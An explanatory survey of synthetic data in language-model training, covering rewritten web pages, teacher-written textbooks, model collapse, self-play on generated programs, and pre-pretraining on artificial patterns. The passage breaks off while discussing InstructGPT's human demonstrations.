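Small models often make factual errors when they rewrite text. Yu and Xiong had an OLMo model with a billion parameters turn pages into questions and answers, and a judge model rated only 34.8 per cent of the results as faithful to the page. After they trained the rewriter with rewards for quality, faithfulness and usefulness as training data, the judge rated 96.1 per cent as faithful. That figure may be too high, because the same judge supplied the faithfulness reward. But in an independent check, the share of outputs in which more than 80 per cent of the names matched the page also rose, from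 62 to 76 per cent.

Rewriting text for training doesn't seem to require a very large model. Niklaus and colleagues compared Gemma models of five sizes and found that models trained on text from the 1-billion-parameter version were slightly better than those trained on text from the 27-billion one. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was a better rewriter than one with 3 billion, but that one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion model and sometimes worse. This is probably because restating a page depends more on reading ability than on knowledge, and a modest model already reads well enough.

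### Writing from a teacher's knowledge

Microsoft's phi models made text written by a teacher model well known. For the first phi model, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, had GPT-3.5 write less than a billion tokens of Python textbooks and exercises. They added about 6 billion tokens of existing code selected by a classifier, so most of the training text was still human. According to Kang and colleagues, the developers of the later phi-4 argue that textbook-style data especially improves reasoning, but acknowledge limited factual grounding and a greater risk of hallucination.

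Kang and colleagues made a similar corpus for their own experiments. They drew keywords at random from Common Crawl to vary the topics, and prompted a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral to write textbook chapters about them for different audiences, with definitions, examples and sometimes exercises. The average chapter had about 450 tokens. The keywords are the only web text used directly in this process. The model's information about each subject, and about how textbooks are written, comes from its pretraining. If it learned little about a subject, nothing in the prompt can correct its mistakes.

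SYNTH, a dataset released by the French company Pleias in 2025, falls between the two methods. Fine-tuned models turn about 50,000 Wikipedia articles, which Wikipedia's editors list as especially important, into questions with reasoning and answers. Many of the facts therefore still come from Wikipedia, although the wording is synthetic. Niklaus and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each of several corpora for about 21 billion tokens. The model trained on SYNTH averaged 10.0 across 12 tests, compared with 11.8 for a strict selection of educational web pages and 13.8 for the filtered web collection of Li and colleagues.

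Niklaus and colleagues were releasing a competing dataset of rewritten pages, FinePhrase, and short training runs with standard tests may not suit a corpus meant for small reasoning models. Still, the result agrees with that of Kang and colleagues, whose models had notably higher loss when trained only on textbooks than when trained on web pages.

### How much synthetic text is best?

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered web pages with model-written textbooks and with web pages that a model had rewritten, either in clear, Wikipedia-like English or as questions and answers. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web pages. But when a third of the tokens were rewritten text and the rest web pages, models trained on large amounts of data reached the same loss 5 to 10 times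 faster. Models trained on one third textbooks overtook those trained only on web pages after about 20 billion tokens, while models trained on two thirds textbooks stayed behind.

In a finer search, the best share of clean rewrites was about 30 per cent. This figure is approximate because the search included 20 and 50 per cent but nothing in between. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5 per cent in small runs and rose with scale. The comparison also favoured the rewrites, because a rewriter can improve much of the text on unfiltered web pages just by tidying it up.

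Niklaus and colleagues used well-filtered pages and found a much higher best share, between 60 and 80 per cent. They measured test scores instead of loss, and their rewrites (tables, tutorials, mathematics problems and lists of common questions) are closer in form to test questions. Rewriting pages as tables with a question attached raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points over Li and colleagues' collection, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, the test of everyday situations, from 9.3 to 7.7. For all four formats, mixing in human web pages did better than using rewrites alone, mainly because it restored the kind of ability that HellaSwag measures.

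Niklaus and colleagues measured how much computing different rewriters need, but neither study counted this cost when looking for the best share. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include it. They start from the usual formula for the loss and let the part that no model can remove depend on *R*, the share of training tokens that are rewrites:

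$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E(R) + F(R, D, T)$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *F* is a penalty for repeating human text, adapted from the one by Lovelace and colleagues, and *T* is the number of distinct human tokens available. They then look for the lowest loss within a fixed computing budget:

$$C = 6ND + 4N_r R D$$

The first term is the compute used for training. The second is the compute used to process each source page and write the new version, with a rewriter that has $N_r$ parameters. Dividing the second term by the first gives the proportion of compute that rewriting adds, (2/3)·*R*·$N_r$/*N*. This proportion falls as the trained model grows. With a share *R* of 32 per cent and a rewriter of 1.7 billion parameters, rewriting adds 213 per cent for a model of 170 million parameters and only 1.6 per cent for one of 22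 billion.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to small runs in which human text was plentiful. For loss on a broad collection of mostly web text, the predicted best share of rewrites rose from under 10 per cent at the smallest compute budget to 32 per cent at 10²² operations. They then trained four models at the larger budget, with shares of 0, 32, 50 and 100 per cent. The 32 per cent model had the lowest loss, 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the model trained without rewrites. It had 22 billion parameters, far more than the other models discussed here, but by the formula for training compute, 10²² operations are enough to train a model of that size on only about 75 billion tokens.

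*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also reports, from runs of about a trillion tokens, that the best share of model-written text is higher for larger models. For the larger model tested, the best share was 25 per cent. This was the highest share tried, so the true best could be higher.

| Experiment | Synthetic text | Measured by | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Pages in clean English | Loss on varied English text | About 30% |
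| Kang and colleagues | Teacher-written textbooks | Loss on varied English text | Often under 5% in small runs, more in larger ones |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | Synthesised documents | Loss and question answering | 12.5% (3 billion parameters), 25% (6 billion) |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Structured rewrites | Average of 12 tests | 60–80% |
| Roberts and colleagues, plentiful human text | Structured rewrites | Loss on mostly web text | Under 10%, rising to 32% |
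| Roberts and colleagues, plentiful human text | Structured rewrites | Loss on mathematics and code | Up to 100% |
| Roberts and colleagues, 5 billion human tokens | Rewrites by a model of the same size | Loss on mostly web text | 13%, rising to 71% |

The best share of rewritten text therefore varies. It is higher when human text is scarce, because the alternative is to train on the same pages again, and each repetition helps less than the last. It is also higher when the test resembles the rewrites, or when the rewriting model has learned something that the web pages lack.

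### Knowledge or new wording?

A rewrite can help because it adds knowledge from the rewriter's training or because it presents the page in a different form. The results for mathematics and code suggest that the added knowledge helped. In Roberts and colleagues' experiments, replacing all the human text with rewrites cut the loss on code from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte at the largest budget. The source pages were general educational text, but the rewriter, SmolLM2, had trained on dedicated collections of mathematics and code. Its rewrites probably passed on some of that material. If so, much of the gain came from human code that the new model never trained on directly.

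To limit such inheritance, Roberts and colleagues ran a second experiment that paired each model with a rewriter of the same size, pretrained on the same 5 billion human tokens. The rewriter was also trained on 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, GLM-5.2. Training on a mix that included the rewriter's output still beat the best run on human text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. Since the rewriter was trained on little text outside the corpus, most of this gain probably came from the new form of the text.

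Paraphrasing human text improves a model only up to a point. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had Llama 3.1 8B write up to 32 paraphrases of each document in a 200-million-token set of web text. Loss on web pages not used in training fell from 3.55 to 3.41 and then levelled off. Going by their average length, the paraphrases came to about 3.7 billion tokens. The researchers estimate that 1.48 times as much human text, or roughly 96 million more tokens, would have given the same improvement. Joining all versions of a document into one long text raised the estimate to 1.64 times. Inserting model-written explanations between parts of the original raised it to 1.80, though some of that gain may come from Llama's wider training.

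Yu and Xiong report larger gains from a rewriter that they retrained as the new model progressed. Their largest model had 2 billion parameters and 4 billion human tokens to train on. With rewrites it averaged 58.6 per cent on nine tests, compared with 54.5 for repetition alone and 57.8 for a model trained on 69.9 billion distinct human tokens. The OLMo rewriter had itself been pretrained on far more human text than the 66 billion tokens that separate the two models, and the new model gained some of the benefit, so the result does not show that rewriting made those tokens unnecessary.

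### Model collapse

In all of these experiments, a model trains on text from a rewriter or teacher, and no further model trains on its output. *Model collapse* can occur when models are trained in succession, each on the previous one's output. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) describes it as a process in which models progressively lose the ability to represent low-probability events.

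Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a certain dialect word, and a "model" is just a table of how often each word occurs. A random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of lacking the word. A table based on a sample without the word gives it a probability of zero, so no later model trained only on text sampled from that table can recover it.

The spread of a continuous quantity shrinks in a similar way. Suppose we draw *n* numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ² and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The new mean is the sample average, and the new variance is the average squared distance from it. The squared distances would average σ² if we measured them from the true mean, but they are smaller when measured from the sample average because it lies in the middle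 of the sample. The shortfall is the squared distance between the sample average and the true mean, which is σ²/*n* on average. The expected new variance is therefore σ²(1 − 1/*n*).

If the next generation draws its *n* numbers from the fitted distribution, it loses the same fraction again. After *t* generations,

$$\mathbb{E}[V_t] = \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}$$

For *n* = 100, 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.366, so about 37 per cent of the variance remains after 100 generations. With *n* = 10,000, 99 per cent remains. These are averages over many chains, and they are raised by a few chains whose variance happens to grow. The median chain with *n* = 100 keeps only about 13 per cent. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, the textbook correction for the bias, stops the average from falling, but the median still drops to about 36 per cent.

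Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process. The models became clearly worse at predicting real text when all the original articles were discarded after the first generation, but the damage was minor when a random 10 per cent of the original data was kept in every generation.

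### Keeping the human data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers have no reason to throw old data away. They let it accumulate, so that each generation trained on the original data and all the synthetic data so far. In the example with the normal distribution, the newest batch in generation *j* is then only 1/*j* of the pool. It moves the average 1/*j* as far, and since the lost variance depends on the square of that movement, the loss is 1/*j*² as large:

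$$\mathbb{E}[V_t] = \sigma^2\prod_{j=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{n j^{2}}\right)$$

For *n* = 100, this never falls below 98.4 per cent, however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit on the error in linear regression. In their experiments with small language models trained on children's stories, loss rose when each generation's data replaced the previous generation's, but not when the data accumulated.

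Accumulation prevents the decline but does not make later generations better than the first, because the pool never contains more than 100 original observations. Training on the whole pool also becomes more expensive as it grows. By the hundredth generation the pool is 100 times as large, and a developer who can afford to train on only a random hundredth of it would use very little human data. Reserving a fixed share of the training data for human data avoids this. If 10 of the 100 numbers in each generation are fresh draws from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 95 per cent of its original value.

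Yu and Xiong offer some evidence from a more realistic setting. They rewrote human pages in several rounds and normally kept the rewrites from earlier rounds. This closed 79 per cent of the gap in test scores between repeating scarce human text and having plenty of it, compared with 57 per cent when they discarded the earlier rewrites. Because every round started from the human pages, the test tells us more about the value of keeping old synthetic text than about the danger of rewriting earlier rewrites.

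Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in the research literature, some of which conflict. Some researchers speak of collapse when error grows without limit over the generations, others when rare events disappear, and others when additional data stops improving the model. A chain of models could lose a few dialect words, and so collapse by the second of these definitions, while getting better at everything else. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that several of the worst predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data.

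### Selecting what to keep

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes, and selection can add information that the model's average output lacks. For example, Yu and Xiong's untrained rewriter was faithful 34.8 per cent of the time, and they report that their judge is 95 per cent accurate. If the judge errs equally often on good and bad outputs, it would accept 33.1 per cent of all outputs correctly and 3.3 per cent by mistake. About 91 per cent of the accepted text would then be faithful, but the judge would reject almost two thirds of the output.

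Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of selection in *Beyond Model Collapse*. Their models got worse at computing the eigenvalues of matrices and summarising news when trained on unselected synthetic data. Using even an imperfect verifier to select the data could prevent this decline.

But filtering for correctness doesn't protect variety, and filtering for typical text reduces it. In the example with the normal distribution, rejecting every number more than two standard deviations from the mean cuts the variance to 77 per cent of its previous value in one generation. Refitting without the filter, with *n* = 100, takes about 26 generations to reduce the variance that much.

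Strict format checks might also discard useful variety. Niklaus and colleagues asked two models to write mathematics problems based on web pages. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each, all of Qwen 3's had both a problem and a solution, but only 68 per cent of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still performed better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to SmolLM2's greater variety, since 115 of Qwen 3's outputs began with the same words, while SmolLM2's most common opening occurred three times.

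### When a small share does harm

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on simple stories. They found that synthetic data could cause collapse even when it was only 1 per cent of the training set. Here collapse means that ever larger training sets stop improving the model.

A simple average illustrates the reason. Suppose a researcher estimates a mean from *D* numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and 1 per cent of them come from a faulty source whose mean is too high by 1. The expected squared error is about 1/*D* + 0.01². With 10,000 numbers, chance and the faulty source contribute equally to the error. With a million, the error is 0.000101, about 100 times what clean data would give, and adding more of the same mixture barely reduces it.

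The calculation assumes that the researcher could have had a million clean numbers instead. But a developer who has run out of human text can only compare the mixture with the human text alone. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where human text was fixed at 200 million tokens, adding paraphrases improved predictions of ordinary web pages even though the paraphrases had a different style.

Rewrites also helped in experiments by Kang and colleagues and by Roberts and colleagues, where human text was plentiful, so scarcity can't explain the benefit. The human training text in those experiments was a biased sample of what the researchers tested. Roberts and colleagues trained on educational pages but also tested on social media and code, and a training mix with 32 per cent rewrites improved predictions even of tweets in African American English. The calculation with the average doesn't allow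 for such bias, because it assumes the human source is exactly right.

Text written by a teacher model fits the pessimistic predictions better than rewrites do. Kang and colleagues say their results with model-written textbooks show patterns of decline like those in the research on model collapse, especially with small data budgets. They see no such decline with rewrites.

### Which conditions resemble actual practice?

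Commercial training looks more like adding synthetic text to human text than replacing it. Developers keep their old crawls, prefer to rewrite human pages rather than earlier rewrites, and filter the results. But newer models do train on text written by older ones. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from earlier GPT models, which had probably trained on synthetic text too. Kang and colleagues tested only one round, and the experiments on longer chains used small models, so there is little evidence about training large models on well-filtered data over many generations.

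Unlabelled model text on the web is a harder case, because developers can't easily keep it separate from human writing or limit its share. Roberts and colleagues avoided most of it by using only pages collected before 2023. A commercial developer who did the same would need another source of information about later events.

The risk is probably greatest for languages with little human text. Oxford Languages warns in *Human-curated vs AI-generated language data* that such languages would lose variety fastest, but it sells human-curated language data and gives no measurements. The claim is consistent with the arithmetic, though, because each round of refitting removes 1 per cent of the variance when a sample has 100 observations and 10 per cent when it has 10.

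## What can a model learn from no human text at all?

A model can get better at predicting English without training on any English, or on the output of a model trained on English. Cowsik and colleagues showed this in a self-play experiment, in which one network, the *generator*, writes programs and another, the *learner*, predicts their output. The learner remains far worse at English than a model trained on it, but its steady improvement suggests that some of what models learn from human text is not specific to human text.

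### Programs as training data

The programs run on a simulated machine with a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Its eight basic instructions move one cell left or right, add or subtract 1, begin or end a loop, read a random byte, and print the current cell. The program `+[.++]` adds 1 to the first cell, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2, producing 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. With unlimited memory and time, such a machine could produce any computable pattern.

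An untrained generator writes random strings of instructions, which in most programming languages would only produce error messages. Cowsik and colleagues therefore defined the machine so that every string runs. An unmatched loop bracket has no effect, the row of cells is circular, and execution stops after a fixed number of steps.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator writes a batch of programs. The experimenters add some programs from earlier rounds, so that the networks don't forget them, and slightly altered copies of programs that earned high rewards.
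2. The machine runs every program and records the bytes it prints.
3. The learner predicts these bytes one at a time, and an update to its parameters lowers the cross-entropy loss.
4. Each program earns a reward, and an update makes the generator more likely to write programs like those that earned the most.

### Which programs should earn a reward?

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding a generator for programs whose output the learner predicted badly. But a short loop can read random bytes and print them. The learner's loss on this output stays at about 8 bits per byte however long training lasts, because the bytes have no pattern to learn. The generator could therefore get the highest reward by producing noise.

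The reward they chose depends on what the learner has recently managed to learn. At round 1,000, for example, they compare the learner's parameters with those at round 500. Patterns that recur in many programs push the parameters the same way again and again, while the effects of noise mostly cancel out, so the overall movement is a record of learnable structure. A program earns a high reward if training on its output would push the parameters strongly along the same line:

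$$r = \left|\,\nabla_\theta L(y)\cdot P\,(\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta_{\text{now}})\right|$$

Here *y* is the program's output, the gradient ∇L measures how the loss on *y* changes with each parameter, and *P* scales each parameter as the learner's optimiser does.

Suppose, ignoring *P*, that the learner has only two parameters, which have moved by (3, 1) since the earlier round. Training on one program's output would move them by a further (2, 1), so that output's reward is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. The learner already predicts a second output almost perfectly, so training on it would move the parameters by only (0.01, 0.01), and its reward is 0.04. A third output is noise. Training on it would move the parameters a lot, by (1, −3), but perpendicular to their earlier movement, so its reward is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 0.

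### How well does the learner predict real data?

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on web text, images, speech, music, DNA, formal mathematics and code, all converted to bytes. It had trained on none of them, so it could use only general prediction methods and the earlier bytes of the same passage. The DNA file contains only eight different symbols. Guessing evenly among all 256 byte values has a loss of 8 bits per byte, and guessing evenly among those eight symbols has a loss of 3. A learner with a million parameters reached 2.29, so it had detected the small alphabet and some further regularity.

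The table gives the loss in bits per byte for learners of this size, trained on programs chosen in different ways.

| Source of programs | Web text | Images | 8-bit audio | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, no generator | 7.75 | 7.83 | 3.93 | 3.02 |
| Generator rewarded for the immediate fall in loss | 7.40 | 7.59 | 3.67 | 3.57 |
| Generator with rewards shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 2.91 | 2.50 |
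| Generator with the chosen reward | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.27 | 2.29 |

The chosen reward is clearly the best of these four. However, the shuffled version, which gives the rewards to the wrong programs, still achieves about three quarters of the chosen reward's improvement over random sampling on web text, and just over a third on images. Much of the benefit for text may therefore come from other parts of the procedure, such as the generator's tendency to repeat itself, rather than from the reward.

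A loss of 5.34 on web text is also very high. In the experiments by Roberts and colleagues, the best mixture of human and rewritten text gave a loss of 0.983 bits per byte, although the model was 22,000 times as large.

Larger learners and longer training do better, and the improvement follows a power law. Cowsik and colleagues trained models of several sizes on up to 34 billion tokens of program output and averaged the predictions of separately trained copies. For each kind of data, they fitted the lowest loss reached with an amount of computing *C*:

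$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

For web text, *b* is 0.123. Ten times as much compute therefore leaves 75 per cent of the gap between the loss and the floor *E*, and halving the gap takes about 280 times as much. The paper lists lower published exponents, between 0.048 and 0.099, for models trained directly on text. For one encoding of the images, *b* is 0.145, compared with 0.065 to 0.10 for direct training. For 8-bit audio, it is 0.26, compared with 0.12 to 0.14.

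These exponents measure how quickly the loss approaches its floor, and the floor can be much higher for a model that has never trained on text. They therefore don't mean that self-play is a better way to learn English.

Random sampling from the same set of possible programs improved much more slowly as compute increased, so a universal machine alone is not enough. Part of the reason is that interesting programs are rare. By round 512, the generator had found programs that print Fibonacci-like sequences, while Cowsik and colleagues found none in 164 million random programs. New learners also predicted text, audio and images better when trained on programs from later in the generator's training than on earlier ones.

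Artificial grammars were a stronger alternative to self-play. Such a grammar is a set of rules for expanding symbols into longer strings, much as a sentence expands into a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Cowsik and colleagues generated random grammars and trained learners on strings from them. These learners did better than self-play on text and code but much worse on images, music and speech. For predicting English alone, a person's knowledge that language has nested phrases helped more than the generator's search.

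### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can often pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without changing their parameters. Cowsik and colleagues gave the learner six such tasks, all in raw bytes. With enough examples, it almost always correctly reversed a string, tracked a stack of items, and looked up a value by its key. It also improved at finding the largest or smallest of several numbers and at adding two numbers. In addition problems, it began to get the lower half of the sum's binary digits right after about four examples, and the upper half by the eighth.

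Models trained on random programs or artificial grammars could not do all six tasks, though those trained on the grammars could look up values. The tasks are similar to what short programs do, so success on them is weak evidence that a model could learn something like translation from a prompt.

### Limits of the experiment

Cowsik and colleagues have tested only models with fewer than 25 million parameters, on passages of up to 4,096 bytes. They suggest that larger models may need a more expressive programming language that lets the generator reuse what it has built.

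The experimenters tuned their settings on web text and DNA, so the results on these two kinds of data are weaker evidence than the rest. The ten ready-made combinations of instructions are also shortcuts for patterns common in programs people write in this type of language. Every method compared had the same shortcuts, so the shortcuts can't explain why self-play did better than random programs, but they may have made the search easier.

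Self-play also gives a model a head start on real data. A 24-million-parameter model that began from the final self-play learner needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that began from random weights. By the end, the difference in loss had narrowed considerably. The comparison excludes the tokens used in self-play, which could number as many as 34 billion, because one learner can serve as the starting point for many later models.

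### Contingent information and universal structure

To explain why predictions of real data improve without real data, Cowsik and colleagues extend the usual formula for the loss:

$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D_c^{-\beta} + C\,D_u^{-\gamma}$$

*N* is again the number of parameters. The data term is now split into two terms, where $D_c$ is the effective amount of contingent information, such as facts, and $D_u$ is the effective amount of universal structure, such as nesting. In self-play, $D_u$ grows with every round while $D_c$ stays at zero, so the last term shrinks and the third doesn't change.

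The loss must be finite even when $D_c$ is zero, because assigning equal probability to every byte value gives a loss of only 8 bits per byte, but the third term as written becomes infinite. Cowsik and colleagues treat this term as a constant that differs between datasets, which in effect assumes that a model that knows nothing has a finite loss.

Without human data, a model couldn't learn most of what people want from a language model. No amount of computing would let it work out that "dog" refers to an animal. Even much of grammar is a matter of convention. A model could learn from programs that sequences often nest, but not that French usually puts adjectives after nouns. A long prompt could supply some of this information, but then people would be providing the human data during use instead of during training.

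A bolder suggestion from the formula is that universal structure may account for an important part of what ordinary models gain from more text. Human text supplies both kinds of information, so both data terms shrink as a corpus grows. If one shrinks in proportion to $D^{-0.3}$ and the other to $D^{-0.1}$, a million times as much text reduces the first to 1.6 per cent of its original size and the second only to 25 per cent. Nearly all further progress then depends on the second. Self-play can reduce only the universal term, and self-play's exponents are similar to those of ordinary training, so the slow term in ordinary training might be the universal one.

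Cowsik and colleagues propose this cautiously, and the evidence for it is thin. Nobody has measured $D_c$ and $D_u$ separately. The self-play exponent also depends on how fast the generator produces new structure, which is unrelated to how fast human text supplies it, so the two exponents could be similar by coincidence. For DNA, the exponents are very different, at 0.435 for self-play and 0.01 to 0.06 for direct training.

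A better test would be to train a model on universal structure before human text. If a lack of this structure limits ordinary models, a model that first trains on easily generated artificial patterns should need less text afterwards. Researchers call this first stage *pre-pretraining*, and several groups have tried it. It relies much more on human data than self-play alone does, since the models go on to train on human text as usual.

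### Training on artificial patterns first

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) use sequences generated by cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the state of its neighbours. Their grid has 12 by 12 cells in ten possible colours, and the rule is a tiny neural network with random parameters. The researchers run the rule from a random starting grid and turn each block of four cells into one token. They discard sequences that a standard compression program can shrink to half their size or less, because these are too repetitive. Each sequence has a new rule, so a model can't rely on memorised rules and has to work out the current one from the earlier grids to predict the next grid.

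After 164 million tokens of automata data, the models trained on ordinary text, mathematics or code. A 400-million-parameter model ended with a perplexity of 16.32 on web text, compared with 17.83 without the automata. That is about 8.5 per cent lower, but only 3 per cent lower when measured in bits per token (4.03 compared with 4.16). With a 3-billion-parameter model, perplexity was still about 6 per cent lower after 98 billion tokens of educational web pages. On a school mathematics test, at least one of 32 attempts was right for 37.9 per cent of the problems, compared with 36.6 per cent without the automata.

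*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler material, sequences generated from tasks such as sorting numbers, removing duplicates and matching brackets. In one experiment, tiny models had to retrieve one of 30 labelled values. Their accuracy was 10 per cent without pretraining and 98 per cent after pretraining on bracket matching. Shuffling the symbols in these sequences removed the benefit, so it came from the symbols' order rather than their frequencies.

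For larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, a first stage that made up 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the training data was enough to improve on standard pretraining. Models trained this way reached the same loss with 55 per cent of the usual web text, 67 per cent of the code or 86 per cent of the mathematics.

It is less clear which part of the network provides the benefit. Lee and colleagues found most of it in the attention layers, which retrieve information from earlier in the passage, and found that keeping the other layers made predictions of web text slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues found that the attention layers helped more with code, while the other layers helped more with ordinary language. The two groups used different artificial data, so both results could be right.

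### Do the gains survive a better baseline?

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, repeated one of the automaton experiments and found that the automaton model's perplexity was 5.4 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. They then changed only the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training, making them 50 times smaller. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0 per cent, and the automaton model with the same change was no better than the ordinary one.

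Stern and colleagues did not retune the amount of automaton data after the change, and doing so might recover some of the advantage. Lee and colleagues had already tried two other ways of setting the starting parameters, and neither came close to matching the automata, but neither involved the scale of the token representations. Jiang and colleagues showed that scrambling a pretrained network's parameters destroys the benefit on their small tasks. That result also leaves open whether an ordinary model could do as well with better starting parameters.

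With good starting values for every method, Stern and colleagues then ran a series of comparisons:

| Comparison | Human text | Parameters | Effect of automata or brackets on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data as an extra | 50 or 100 million tokens | 336 million | Lower loss |
| Artificial data as an extra | 1 billion tokens | 336 million | No clear difference |
| Equal computing, scarce text | 100 million tokens, repeated | 561 to 708 million | Higher loss |
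| Equal computing, plentiful text | As much as the budget allows | 179 to 561 million | No significant gain |
| Equal number of tokens, long training | About 50 billion tokens | 881 million | No gain |

The first two rows fit the formula with $D_c$ and $D_u$ quite well. A small corpus contains few examples of copying and nesting, so artificial ones help. A corpus of a billion tokens already seems to contain enough of them. This makes it less likely that models trained on trillions of tokens are limited by a lack of universal structure, at least of the kind found in brackets and automata.

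The result for scarce text is the most relevant to replacing human data, because the only alternative to artificial patterns was to train on the same 100 million tokens again. Repeating them worked better than spending even 1 per cent of the computing on artificial patterns. However, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the budget covered only about three passes over the text, and text repeated so few times keeps most of its value. The experiment doesn't show what would happen after 30 passes, when another pass would help much less.

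Stern and colleagues also found a problem with how earlier studies compared artificial data with human text. Those studies trained the comparison model on some text, then restarted the optimiser before the main run. When Stern and colleagues did this, the restart itself made the final loss worse. This might partly explain why Lee and colleagues found that 164 million automaton tokens were a better first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of human text.

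### The evidence from larger models

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in the largest study, *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, mostly using brackets for the first stage. Brackets raised the average score on ten tests of reading, science and common sense by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four training-data mixtures. The gain averaged 0.6 points in the 7-billion-parameter model.

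Yamaguchi and colleagues' most practical result comes from a 3-billion-parameter model. With the bracket stage, it scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of ordinary data, while the model without it reached 62.0 after 84 billion. The bracket stage therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens for about 1 per cent more computing. This is a favourable example, because this data mixture had shown the largest gains at that size. A model of the same size trained on the mixture used for Olmo 3 gained nothing, and they could not find out why.

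The gains may come from practice at finding the right earlier position in a sequence. The models became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage in all 12 cases, while their scores on a grammar test rose and fell without a consistent pattern. Earlier researchers had thought that brackets prepare a model for grammar, since sentences have nested phrases too. To match a closing bracket, a model must find the right earlier position, and it must do the same to predict a cell in an automaton. Removing duplicates requires only a record of which symbols have occurred, and training first on that task lowered the average score by 7.2 points.

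This explanation is plausible, but Jiang and colleagues found that removing duplicates was among the most helpful tasks for both language and code. The results may differ because of the amount of training. Jiang and colleagues varied it and found that a little was often enough, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues used the same 500 steps for each task.

The two 2026 studies that seem to conflict measured different things. Yamaguchi and colleagues report test scores and claim no improvement in loss, while Stern and colleagues mainly report loss. Yamaguchi and colleagues also used only one method of setting the starting parameters, and most of their results come from single runs. Nobody has tested whether the kind of change that removed the gains in the smaller model would also remove them in a model with 3 or 7 billion parameters.

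Part of the disagreement is about whether anything from the first stage lasts. Stern and colleagues kept measuring how well their models predicted brackets, automata and code after the switch to ordinary text, and the loss on all three began to rise immediately. A model could get worse at predicting automata and still keep a general ability to find earlier items, as the retrieval results suggest. But the models also got worse at code, which shares most of its tokens with ordinary text, so Stern and colleagues suspect that the more general skills fade too.

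Mixing 5 per cent artificial patterns into every batch throughout training prevented the forgetting but did not significantly lower the loss on human text, although the researchers had not tuned those runs.

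## What do human demonstrations and preferences add after pretraining?

A base model may continue a question instead of answering it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) illustrates this with GPT-3. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 wrote more requests of the same sort, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable continuation, because a web page with one such exercise often has others. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human demonstrations and preferences, began telling the story of people who went to the moon.

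### Demonstrations

InstructGPT is old, but its training is unusually well documented. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from customers, and the contractors wrote the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on these answers was enough to make people prefer the model to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples.

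The model went through the demonstrations 16 times. Its loss on answers not used in training started rising after the first pass, but people's ratings of its responses kept improving. The loss penalises any departure from one contractor's wording, even though a reader will accept many different answers to the same question.

Demonstrations also have to resemble what users will ask for. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. These collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification. People preferred the FLAN model to the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations 30 per cent of the time, and the T0 model 27 per cent of the time. Classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about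 57 per cent.

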